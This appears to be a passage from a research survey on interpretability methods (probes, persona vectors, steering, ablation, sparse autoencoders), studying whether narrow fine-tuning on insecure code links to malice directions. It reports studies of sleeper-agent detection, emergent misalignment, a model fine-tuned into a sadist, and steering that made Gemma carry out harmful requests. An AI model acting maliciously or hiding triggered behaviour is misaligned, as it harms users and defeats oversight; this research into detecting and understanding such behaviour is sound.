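The choice of direction can greatly change the measured association. In the example, formality has a cosine of 0.6 with the difference of means and 0 with the probe direction, so it appears strongly tied to malice under the first method but not under the second. The difference of means describes how activations move, on average, when malice changes, while the probe direction describes how best to tell whether malice has changed. Fine-tuning that made a model more formal would raise its malice score under the first method and leave it unchanged under the second. Which score better predicts behaviour depends on what the later layers do with the activations, which can't be determined from geometry alone.

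Marks and Tegmark compared probes with the difference of means on true and false statements. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference of means gave directions with more influence on the model's answers. Their formula connecting the two methods multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within the groups. This tilts the direction away from interfering features, much as a probe does.

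### Moral Foundations Theory

Both of the 2026 studies take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed. According to the theory, human moral judgement draws on several innate concerns:

- care/harm: compassion, and dislike of others' suffering
- fairness/cheating: justice, rights and honest dealing
- loyalty/betrayal: allegiance to one's group
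- authority/subversion: respect for legitimate leaders and traditions
- sanctity/degradation: purity, and disgust at contamination
- liberty/oppression: resistance to domination, a later addition

Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Other psychologists dispute this structure. The Theory of Dyadic Morality, for example, reduces most moral judgements to perceived harm.

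*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied fewer and smaller models, all base models, but used more tightly controlled texts.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
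|---|---|---|
| Models | Base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral 7B | OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B |
| Foundations | Five, without liberty | Six |
| Texts for the directions | About 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation | 32 moral sentences per foundation, each with a neutral twin |
| Main contrast | Breaches of social convention | The neutral twins |
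| Activations | Last token, at every layer | Average over all tokens, at every layer |
| Direction | Difference of means | Probe weights |
| Main test | Reddit posts with human labels | Eight held-out pairs per foundation |

### Agreement with human labels

Yu and colleagues started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, an established set of scenarios. One care scenario describes a girl who laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. The researchers used a language model to write more scenarios in the same style, and human experts reviewed them. In a separate check, 39 participants gave the original scenarios an average wrongness rating of 3.45 out of 5 and the new ones 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant.

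The team then projected Reddit posts onto each direction and compared posts that people had labelled with that foundation to non-moral posts. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For every foundation in every base model, the AUC was above 0.55 at the best layer. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average, 0.66. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect, with a median of 0.61 across the base models, and loyalty was the hardest, with 0.56.

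These figures are modest, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable. With an AUC of 0.66, a non-moral post outscores a moral one about a third of the time. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the best layer using the same posts and considered only layers where the typical moral post scored higher than the typical non-moral one. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the reverse was true in 33% of layers. Some loss of accuracy is expected, though, because the direction was built from short invented scenarios and the language on Reddit is very different.

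Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the strength of the directions, measured mainly as the distance between the two groups' scores in within-group standard deviations. This distance rose by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but fell by 0.09 to 0.34 for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It hardly changed in Llama-3.1-70B. The team measured these changes at the base model's best layer, which favours the base model, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases. The most striking change was a fall in the share of layers with a reversed direction, from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B.

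A researcher would therefore need to measure moral directions in the exact model they plan to fine-tune. This could be difficult for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the models in the insecure-code experiments. Yu and colleagues found frequent reversals in the middle layers of its general-purpose relatives, the 32B versions of Qwen2.5.

### The angles between foundations

Reblitz-Richardson's probes accurately distinguished moral sentences from their neutral counterparts. In OLMo-2 1B, all six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one of the 16 layers, and none fell below 87.5% in any layer. The lowest accuracy was 81% in OLMoE, a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

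The angles between the foundations' directions are more informative. In the seventh layer of OLMo-2 1B (counting from zero), their cosines ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority, with an average of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. The average was similar in OLMoE and slightly lower in OLMo-2 7B. The cosines would be close to 1 if the models had a single direction for "this text is about morality", and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions are distinct but share a common component.

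Neither study found the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's test could hardly have detected it, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which made 0.10 the lowest possible p-value. Yu and colleagues measured the distances between the foundations' score distributions instead of the angles between directions. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12.

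The size of the cosines depends heavily on how the directions are computed. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced the probe directions with differences of means, the average cosine in the first layer rose from 0.22 to 0.41. The probe direction and the difference-of-means direction for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.67 to 0.72. A cosine of 0.3 between two moral directions, or between a moral direction and a code direction, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

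The directions also depend on the texts used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions for OLMo-2 7B from 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes and compared it with the first, using differences of means for both. The cosine between the two directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. These values are higher than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, but lower than the average cosine of about 0.41 between different foundations within the first dataset. Noise is part of the reason, since the second set used only five vignettes per foundation. Even so, a direction labelled "authority" may reflect the particular sentences used to compute it as much as it reflects authority.

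### Learning the task instead of reading the model

A probe might succeed because it has memorised its training examples, even if the activations don't represent the property in any useful way. Reblitz-Richardson's probes each have 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, including random ones, so only its performance on new examples is evidence that the activations represent the property.

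Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe's high accuracy on test text may not be enough to establish what a model's representations encode. They trained probes on ELMo's activations to identify parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word was assigned a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the same words recur in the test text, a probe can do well on the control task by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

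A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were more selective by 5.4 points.

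*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using controls but criticises this design. The control task gives "love" one fixed label, although in real English the word can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution is therefore pure memorisation, and the task hardly resembles language.

The original design needs changing for moral sentences because whole sentences rarely recur. A probe trained on a random label for each sentence would score 50% on new ones. A harder control would give the same random label to all sentences on one topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a comparable design for probes that predict whether an intermediate state from a model's reasoning will help it reach the right answer. One control gives every state at the same position in the reasoning a single random label, and another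 shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUC points in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. In a dataset of insecure code, the programming task or the library would take the place of position.

In Reblitz-Richardson's results, the same kind of probe scored 51% on OLMo-2 1B before pretraining, 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned from text.

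### Reading words or topics instead of morality

The model may still have learned only the meanings of individual words. The probes already scored between 94% and 100% after a single layer, before the model had done much to combine words. That suggests word choice is nearly enough to identify these moral sentences. Accuracy on them can't show whether the model represents anything subtler, such as whether an act was justified.

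The usual remedy is to match each moral text with a neutral one of the same length, structure and topic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the average activations of such pairs cancels what the paired texts share. Reblitz-Richardson shows the effect of matching on six unrelated, non-moral properties, such as tense and grammaticality. Their average cosine was 0.013 when each text had its own neutral twin. When all six used the same pool of neutral sentences, the average was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations.

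Most of the similarity between directions for unrelated topics comes from subtracting the same neutral average. Let a and b be the average activations for two unrelated topics and n the average for the neutral pool, and suppose all three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The two directions are a − n and b − n. Their dot product is n·n = 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. Someone who compared both insecure code and cruel advice with the same neutral text would therefore find a cosine of about this size even if the two were unrelated.

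The low cosines for matched non-moral properties do not quite prove that the foundations share something specifically moral. Care and fairness are varieties of one thing, unlike tense and grammaticality, so a more demanding comparison would use six kinds of emotion or six kinds of illness. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common component could be emotional charge and says the missing control is a set of emotional but non-moral sentences.

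Yu and colleagues checked the sentiment of their scenarios and found that they were not generally more negative than the breaches of convention. However, average sentiment was −0.19 for the authority foundation and +0.21 for loyalty, compared with +0.01 for the conventions, so tone could have influenced those two directions. The influence of topic is a greater concern. The team used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large learned set, to find features close to the moral directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these included features for graphic descriptions of suffering, but also for disease prevention, organisational management and the job titles of assistants.

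A stronger safeguard is to include cases in which the suspected confound has the opposite correlation with the label. Marks and Tegmark used statements about which country a city is in, and their negations. A model tends to assign higher probability to the true statements in the original set (a correlation of 0.85), but to the false ones in the negated set (−0.63), because "France" is a likely continuation of "Paris is not in". A direction that identifies true statements in both sets can't be tracking probability alone. A similar test for moral content would include both cruel acts described in mild language and kind acts described in violent language.

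### Information the model does not use

A probe can also detect information that does not affect what the model writes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing. They regard probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests such as steering and ablation. Yu and colleagues ran such a test and shifted most models' answers to a moral questionnaire. Reblitz-Richardson describes similar checks as preliminary because they lacked a comparison with random directions.

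Even without evidence for the use claim, a probe might forecast behaviour, because a good indicator does not have to be a cause. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger activates. They built a direction from simple pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. The direction distinguished triggered from normal inputs with an AUC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. That result may be unusually favourable, since the two kinds of input differed so much that many directions would have separated them. The direction also detected a behaviour that training had already installed, which is easier than predicting one before training.

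### Code and medical advice

Neither of the moral foundations studies projects fine-tuning data, such as code or medical advice, onto its moral directions. The study by Yu and colleagues has only an incidental connection to such data, because two of the sparse autoencoders were trained partly on data released by Betley and colleagues.

Several other studies supply parts of the comparison. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses differences of means to construct a direction for correct code, which could serve as the task side. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses the same method to construct a direction for harmful behaviour, contrasting answers that a judge scored as harmful with harmless ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on both insecure code and bad medical advice, but their distance measure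 involves no moral direction. They found no clear relationship between distance and evil answers before fine-tuning, so the pattern they reported came from the training.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closest. It extracts the three main components of the activation differences for insecure code and for toxic text, and finds that the second component for code closely matches the first for toxic text. This is suggestive, but three components from each dataset give nine pairs, and the highest of nine cosine similarities will be higher than a typical one. A fair baseline would be the best match between the components for toxic text and those for a harmless coding dataset with the same format.

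Code with ordinary bugs would make a good baseline for insecure code, which may differ from secure code in quality as well as morality. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. "Value" here refers to this likelihood of success, not to moral values. On 225 programming problems, correct solutions tended to score higher than versions with bugs, syntax errors, shuffled lines or obscure variable names. Insecure code might differ from secure code along the same direction because it is worse code. Showing a moral difference would require evidence that insecure code lies further along a harm direction than code that is equally faulty but harmless.

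Good and bad medical advice both concern health and suffering, so both may score highly on a care direction. Only the difference in score between good and bad answers to the same question would be informative.

Even that difference may be small, because the foundation directions indicate which moral concern a text raises, not which side the author takes. Posts that condemn cruelty and posts that recommend it both fall under care. Reblitz-Richardson's work on dilemmas points to a similar limit. In 300 sentences that set two foundations against each other, such as one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, the two foundations' directions accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Spillover concerns how the model acts when such considerations conflict. A more suitable moral direction would come from contrasting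 answers that act on a value with answers that violate it in the same situation.

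## Steering and ablation tests of persona and preference directions

Persona vectors come close to this design. Researchers compute each vector from two sets of the model's answers, one that expresses a trait such as malice and one that does not. Steering with the vector partly tests whether the model uses that direction.

### From reading activations to changing them

Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can detect information the model never uses. An intervention avoids this problem by changing the activations at one layer and letting the later layers run as usual. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from the changed activations. Since any large change disturbs a model, researchers also try random directions of the same length and check that the output is still coherent.

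Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far a probe's direction can differ from what a model uses. They took a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how much a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

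The team then removed small sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Part of the gap between the first two sets arose because the team had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. On held-out statements, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones, while changing fewer answers. A high cosine between a code direction and a probe for malice could therefore come mostly from features that have little effect on what the model writes.

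How researchers fit a probe also affects how well it works as an intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fit without a penalty on large weights could predict their target well but still fail as interventions. Probes fit with a penalty mostly avoided this problem when the penalty's strength was chosen to make interventions work best.

### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for chat models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method to base models, which continue a text instead of following instructions. Their procedure has five steps:

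1. Write prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that suppress it. For malice, one prompt describes a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and its counterpart describes an Alex with a strong ethical compass. Each then begins a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Twenty situations and five phrasings give 100 prompts per trait.
2. Let the model continue each prompt.
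3. Ask a judge model, here GPT-4.1-mini, to score each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Keep only those that are coherent and that show the intended behaviour, using a threshold of 50.
4. Record the activations at one layer and average them over the generated tokens. Then average over all the continuations with the trait (h̄⁺) and, separately, over all those without it (h̄⁻).
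5. Subtract one average from the other to get the persona vector, v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

A model often fails to act out the description, especially early in training. Without the judging step, ordinary continuations would be included in the malicious average and weaken the contrast.

To steer the model, the team adds the vector to the activation h at the same layer for each generated token:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

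Here ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so c is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the average activation length. This makes results comparable between training stages whose activations differ greatly in length. For malice, the team used c = 0.5 at layer 16, which is a large value.

The test uses 20 new situations that do not mention the trait, with ten continuations each. The steering effect is the rise in the judge's trait score. In the fully pretrained OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, steering raised the average score for evil by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5. The standard deviation of the change was 26.5, which suggests that steering made a minority of the continuations very malicious and left most almost unchanged.

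### Persona vectors during pretraining

OLMo-3-7B suits this research because its developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 of them.

The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. This estimate may be late, because the method needs coherent text, which the earliest checkpoints can't produce. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect at about the same point, while the vector for humour had little effect even at the end of pretraining.

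At five checkpoints, the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as those of random vectors and of vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the continuations. The shuffled vectors are the stricter control because they come from the same continuations as the real ones and differ only in which continuations are labeled malicious.

Early vectors also steered the finished chat model, though later ones tended to steer it more strongly. The early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from later ones. The first usable vector had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining, and the cosine with that final vector rose steadily as training went on.

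OLMo-3's developers turned the base model into a chat model in three stages, and the team tested the vectors after each. SFT reduced the steering effect only for impoliteness, which makes sense because the example answers are polite. DPO reduced it for evil and sycophancy. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, made little further difference. The comparison of the base and SFT models is less reliable than the later ones, because the team also switched to a chat format and adjusted the steering strength for chat models. A smaller steering effect means the model became harder to push towards a trait, but the direction may still be there.

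The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Persona vectors already worked at its first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Most vectors from pretraining also steered the chat version, except those for evil, the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, out of about 15 trillion, had almost no effect on the chat model. The evidence that early evil directions survive later training is therefore good for the first model but weak for Apertus.

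These results make it plausible that associations between tasks and character exist before alignment training. If pretraining alone gives a model a direction for malice, the pretraining text could also link that direction to insecure code, for example through discussions of hackers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not look for links to any task, but they found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during pretraining, and they suggest that the two may be intertwined.

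A researcher could therefore look for such associations in a base model, but the findings might not hold for the chat model. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, computed vectors for 20 human values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. The team compared the cosines between the vectors with the distances on the circle. The best method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. A direction may thus persist through post-training while its angles to other directions change, and the association hypothesis is about those angles.

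### Several vectors for one trait

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from everyday dialogues and short stories. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector made the model more malicious. Averaged over tests on all three kinds of text, the increase was 12.8 points for the vector from character descriptions, 9.9 for dialogues and 12.2 for stories. The vector from stories was more effective on dialogues than the vector from dialogues. Replacing the judge with a model from another company changed the vectors much less, and matching vectors from descriptions had cosines of at least 0.93.

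The vectors produced somewhat different kinds of malice. In OLMo-3-7B, steering with the vector from descriptions more often produced characters who lash out when challenged. The vector from dialogues more often produced characters who justify harm by their ideals, and rarely produced sadism. The cosine between insecure code and "evil" could therefore depend on which of these vectors a researcher uses.

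*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why vectors with low cosines can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix that approximates how a small change at one layer affects the output. If J·v₀ = 0, steering with v and with v + v₀ has approximately the same effect. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the output depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have identical effects despite a cosine of −0.8, so steering experiments can't determine which is the "true" direction.

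High cosines can also mislead. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for workplace values such as integrity, compliance and accountability. They first contrasted answers that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that disregarded them. The resulting vectors mostly captured compliance in general, so their cosines with one another were 0.91 to 0.94. They then contrasted answers to a prompt listing all the relevant values with answers to a prompt that left one out, and kept the pairs in which compliance with that value changed. This reduced the absolute cosines to between 0.09 and 0.45, but the vectors still did not give independent control over each value.

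The same problem could affect a study of insecure code. If a researcher tells a model to write insecure code in one experiment and to give cruel advice in another, the directions found in both experiments may partly represent following a harmful instruction. They would then overlap even if the model didn't associate insecure code with cruelty.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector's angles to other vectors are meaningful. Abootorabi and colleagues tested methods that adjust a vector until it produces the desired outputs. These steered about as well as methods based on average activations, but the cosines between their vectors had almost no relationship to Schwartz's circle. Vectors that matched the circle more closely had an advantage, because steering towards one value with them also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. This is closer to the evidence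 required to support the association hypothesis, since it shows an effect on values the researchers didn't steer.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard contrast does not recover an evil vector in every model, because some models treat malice as a safety matter. In such a model, researchers might find no association between code and malice only because they failed to find the malice direction.

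### Directions that can steer but are not necessary

Steering shows at most that a direction is *sufficient*, meaning that pushing along it changes the behaviour. It does not show that the direction is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour depends on it when nobody is steering. Ablation tests necessity by removing the part of each activation that lies along the direction. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the formula is:

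h ← h − (h · v̂)v̂

Steering and ablation gave very different results in a study by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They showed Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and recorded which task it chose to do. From these choices, they scored how strongly the model preferred each task. They trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87, and this fell only to 0.83 when the topic was also new.

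The team added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that the model chose a given task went from about 0.01 when they steered against it to about 0.99 when they steered towards it. The steering vector was at most 6% as long as a typical activation, far smaller than in the persona experiments, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

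Removing the direction, even at the layer where steering had worked best, left the model's usual choice unchanged for 98% to 99% of pairs.

A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model adds up ten signals, each equal to 1, and chooses task A if the total is positive. Subtracting 20 from one signal changes the total from 10 to −10, so the model switches to task B. Setting that signal to zero instead leaves a total of 9, so the model still chooses A. The signal is sufficient to change the choice when steering pushes it far beyond its normal value, but it is not necessary for choosing A because the other nine signals already make the total positive.

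Gilg and colleagues found some evidence of such redundancy. They removed the direction from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well as the original for familiar kinds of task, but did much worse on new topics. The remaining information was therefore not just a copy of what they had removed, and the model may make many choices using information specific to each topic.

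Their control complicates this explanation, because removing a random direction changed the model's choice for between 4% and 25% of pairs, more than removing the preference direction did. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction may overlap with several directions the model uses. Another possibility is that almost any random direction includes a few very large dimensions, so removing that direction changes the activations more. Comparing how much each removal changes the activations would help to separate these explanations. The team also notes that removing a single direction among 5,376 dimensions may be too little, and that testing this would require removing several directions at once.

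Removing other directions does change behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examined a behaviour it calls derailing, using two sets of 50 test items. Removing the direction for derailing reduced the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 in one set and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The direction was removed at all 80 layers because later layers can restore what an earlier layer has lost. The choice of layer also mattered in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studied whether a small Qwen model answers in Chinese or English. Removing the language direction changed little in early and middle layers, but at layer 24 it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. The paper still does not call the direction strictly necessary, because the model may fall back on English when the signal is missing.

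The distinction between sufficient and necessary directions matters for spillover. If steering along a malice direction is sufficient to make a model malicious, training on insecure code could do the same by pushing activations as far along that direction, even if the direction is not necessary for malice. But removing the direction might not prevent spillover, because the model could become malicious through other directions.

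A direction that is sufficient to change choices in one model may not be sufficient in another. The probe predicted preferences better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, with a correlation of 0.95, but steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06. Gilg and colleagues tested only ten pairs on Qwen, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It is still a clear example of a direction that carries information about preferences although steering did not show that the model uses it.

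They also fine-tuned the Qwen model into a sadist, using malicious answers and harmful medical and financial advice from research on emergent misalignment. The original probe could not predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and a probe trained on the sadist could not predict the original model's (0.05). Probes transferred better when a prompt supplied the persona, at least on Gemma, and also for several milder characters that other researchers had trained into a Llama model. A direction measured before fine-tuning may therefore not track the same thing afterwards, especially if the training changes the model's character a lot.

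The preference direction affected more than the choice of task. When the team steered Gemma along it throughout a conversation, the model carried out 65% of harmful requests, up from 0%. The side effects of steering can also depend on which persona is already active. Steering made Gemma's answers to open-ended questions more evil when a prompt told it to play a sadist, but not when it had its ordinary assistant persona.

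### Forecasting the side effects of steering

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such effects on a much larger scale and tried to predict them. They listed 67 behaviours, including showing empathy, asking for clarification, refusing borderline requests and adding security defences to code. They steered three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards one behaviour at a time and measured changes in all the others.

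For each behaviour, the team computed a direction from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered the model along each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, which ranged from coding tasks to messages from upset customers, and generated four answers per prompt at each strength. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the team fitted a line to the scores as a function of steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts to get Mᵢⱼ, which measures how much steering towards behaviour i changes behaviour j. The full table of slopes required about 128,000 answers per model.

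This directly measures associations between behaviours, because it records what the model does rather than how similar two vectors are. The team measured side effects only from directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to represent, which numbered between 47 and 52 depending on the model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. But about 64% of the variation in the table followed a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and brief answers. For example, steering towards initiative also produced more examples and explanations. Many of the associations therefore reflect how much the model writes rather than what it values, although about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the team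 removed this pattern.

Many effects also depended on which trait in a pair was steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't represent this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever trait is steered. The best version of cosine that the team tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction also did not predict a smaller effect on refusals.

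To forecast side effects without steering, Ong and colleagues used between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model. They fitted two things to these answers:

- a matrix W, the *propagation map*, which predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the layer where steering would take place
- a probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer

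If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, then Wvᵢ estimates how the push will look when it reaches the later layer. The forecast is the inner product of this vector with the probe:

M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

A positive result means that steering towards behaviour i should increase behaviour j, and a negative result means it should reduce j. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), the probes are r₁ = v₁ and r₂ = v₂, and W maps v₁ to (1, 2) and v₂ to (−1, 1). The forecast effect of behaviour 1 on behaviour 2 is then ⟨(1, 2), (0, 1)⟩ = 2, and the forecast effect of 2 on 1 is ⟨(−1, 1), (1, 0)⟩ = −1. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0, so it would predict no effect in either direction.

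The team tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects it had held back, and only for targets that the probes could detect reliably. It checked whether the strongest tenth of the forecasts had the correct sign and how well the forecasts ranked the effects of a new steering direction.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, propagation forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
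| Correct sign, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation, propagation forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Highest rank correlation that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Always guessing the more common sign was correct 50% to 58% of the time. The propagation forecast clearly beats this baseline, but its advantage over cosine in predicting signs is small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage in ranking is more convincing. It can also make predictions for behaviours that have no working steering direction, because it needs only a probe for each target.

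The forecasts were worse at identifying the largest side effects. Which effects were largest depended mostly on the target, because some behaviours change easily no matter what is steered. Averaging how much each target had changed in other experiments identified them more often. The forecasts flagged only about a fifth of the large effects, but they gave the right sign for at least 90% of those they flagged. The judge's scores are another weakness. When one author rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, agreement met the team's standard for only four.

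Both W and the probes come from text that the model wrote without steering, so they record correlations in ordinary activations. The forecasts show that these correlations can help predict the results of an intervention. This is more encouraging for the association hypothesis than the weak relationship between word associations and behaviour in the earlier bias research.

One of the 67 behaviours, adding security defences, is closely related to the insecure-code data. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards this behaviour raised its initiative by 0.92 points, one of the largest side effects in that model. Training on insecure code would push the other way, but the list includes no measure of malice or hostility to humans. A researcher could train a probe for one of these traits, then calculate the forecast for a direction that separates insecure from secure code.

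Even then, the forecast would apply to steering rather than fine-tuning. Ong and colleagues add the same vector at every token, whereas fine-tuning changes weights in many layers and can affect different prompts differently, as in the GPT-4.1 results with the educational data. The two are closest when fine-tuning amounts to adding one constant vector, which is possible with a simple LoRA adapter. The formula could then use that vector in place of vᵢ, but to make a forecast before training, researchers would first have to estimate the vector from the dataset.

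## Comparisons of models before and after narrow fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, researchers can measure its effect on the activations directly instead of estimating it from the dataset. They run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Interpreting the difference is harder, because comparing it with a persona vector helps only if someone has already guessed the right trait.

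Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided this guess in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by using a sparse autoencoder, which provides millions of candidate directions without anyone choosing them by hand.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each feature i in a sparse autoencoder's large learned set has its own direction dᵢ in activation space. Given an activation h, the autoencoder computes a strength aᵢ for every feature, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

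ĥ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Because only k features can be active at once, the error is lowest when the features match patterns that recur in the text.

The autoencoder can have many more features than the activations have dimensions. Suppose each activation is two numbers, k is 1, and the features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly by giving the third feature a strength of 5. Without that feature, it would need both of the others, which k = 1 does not allow.

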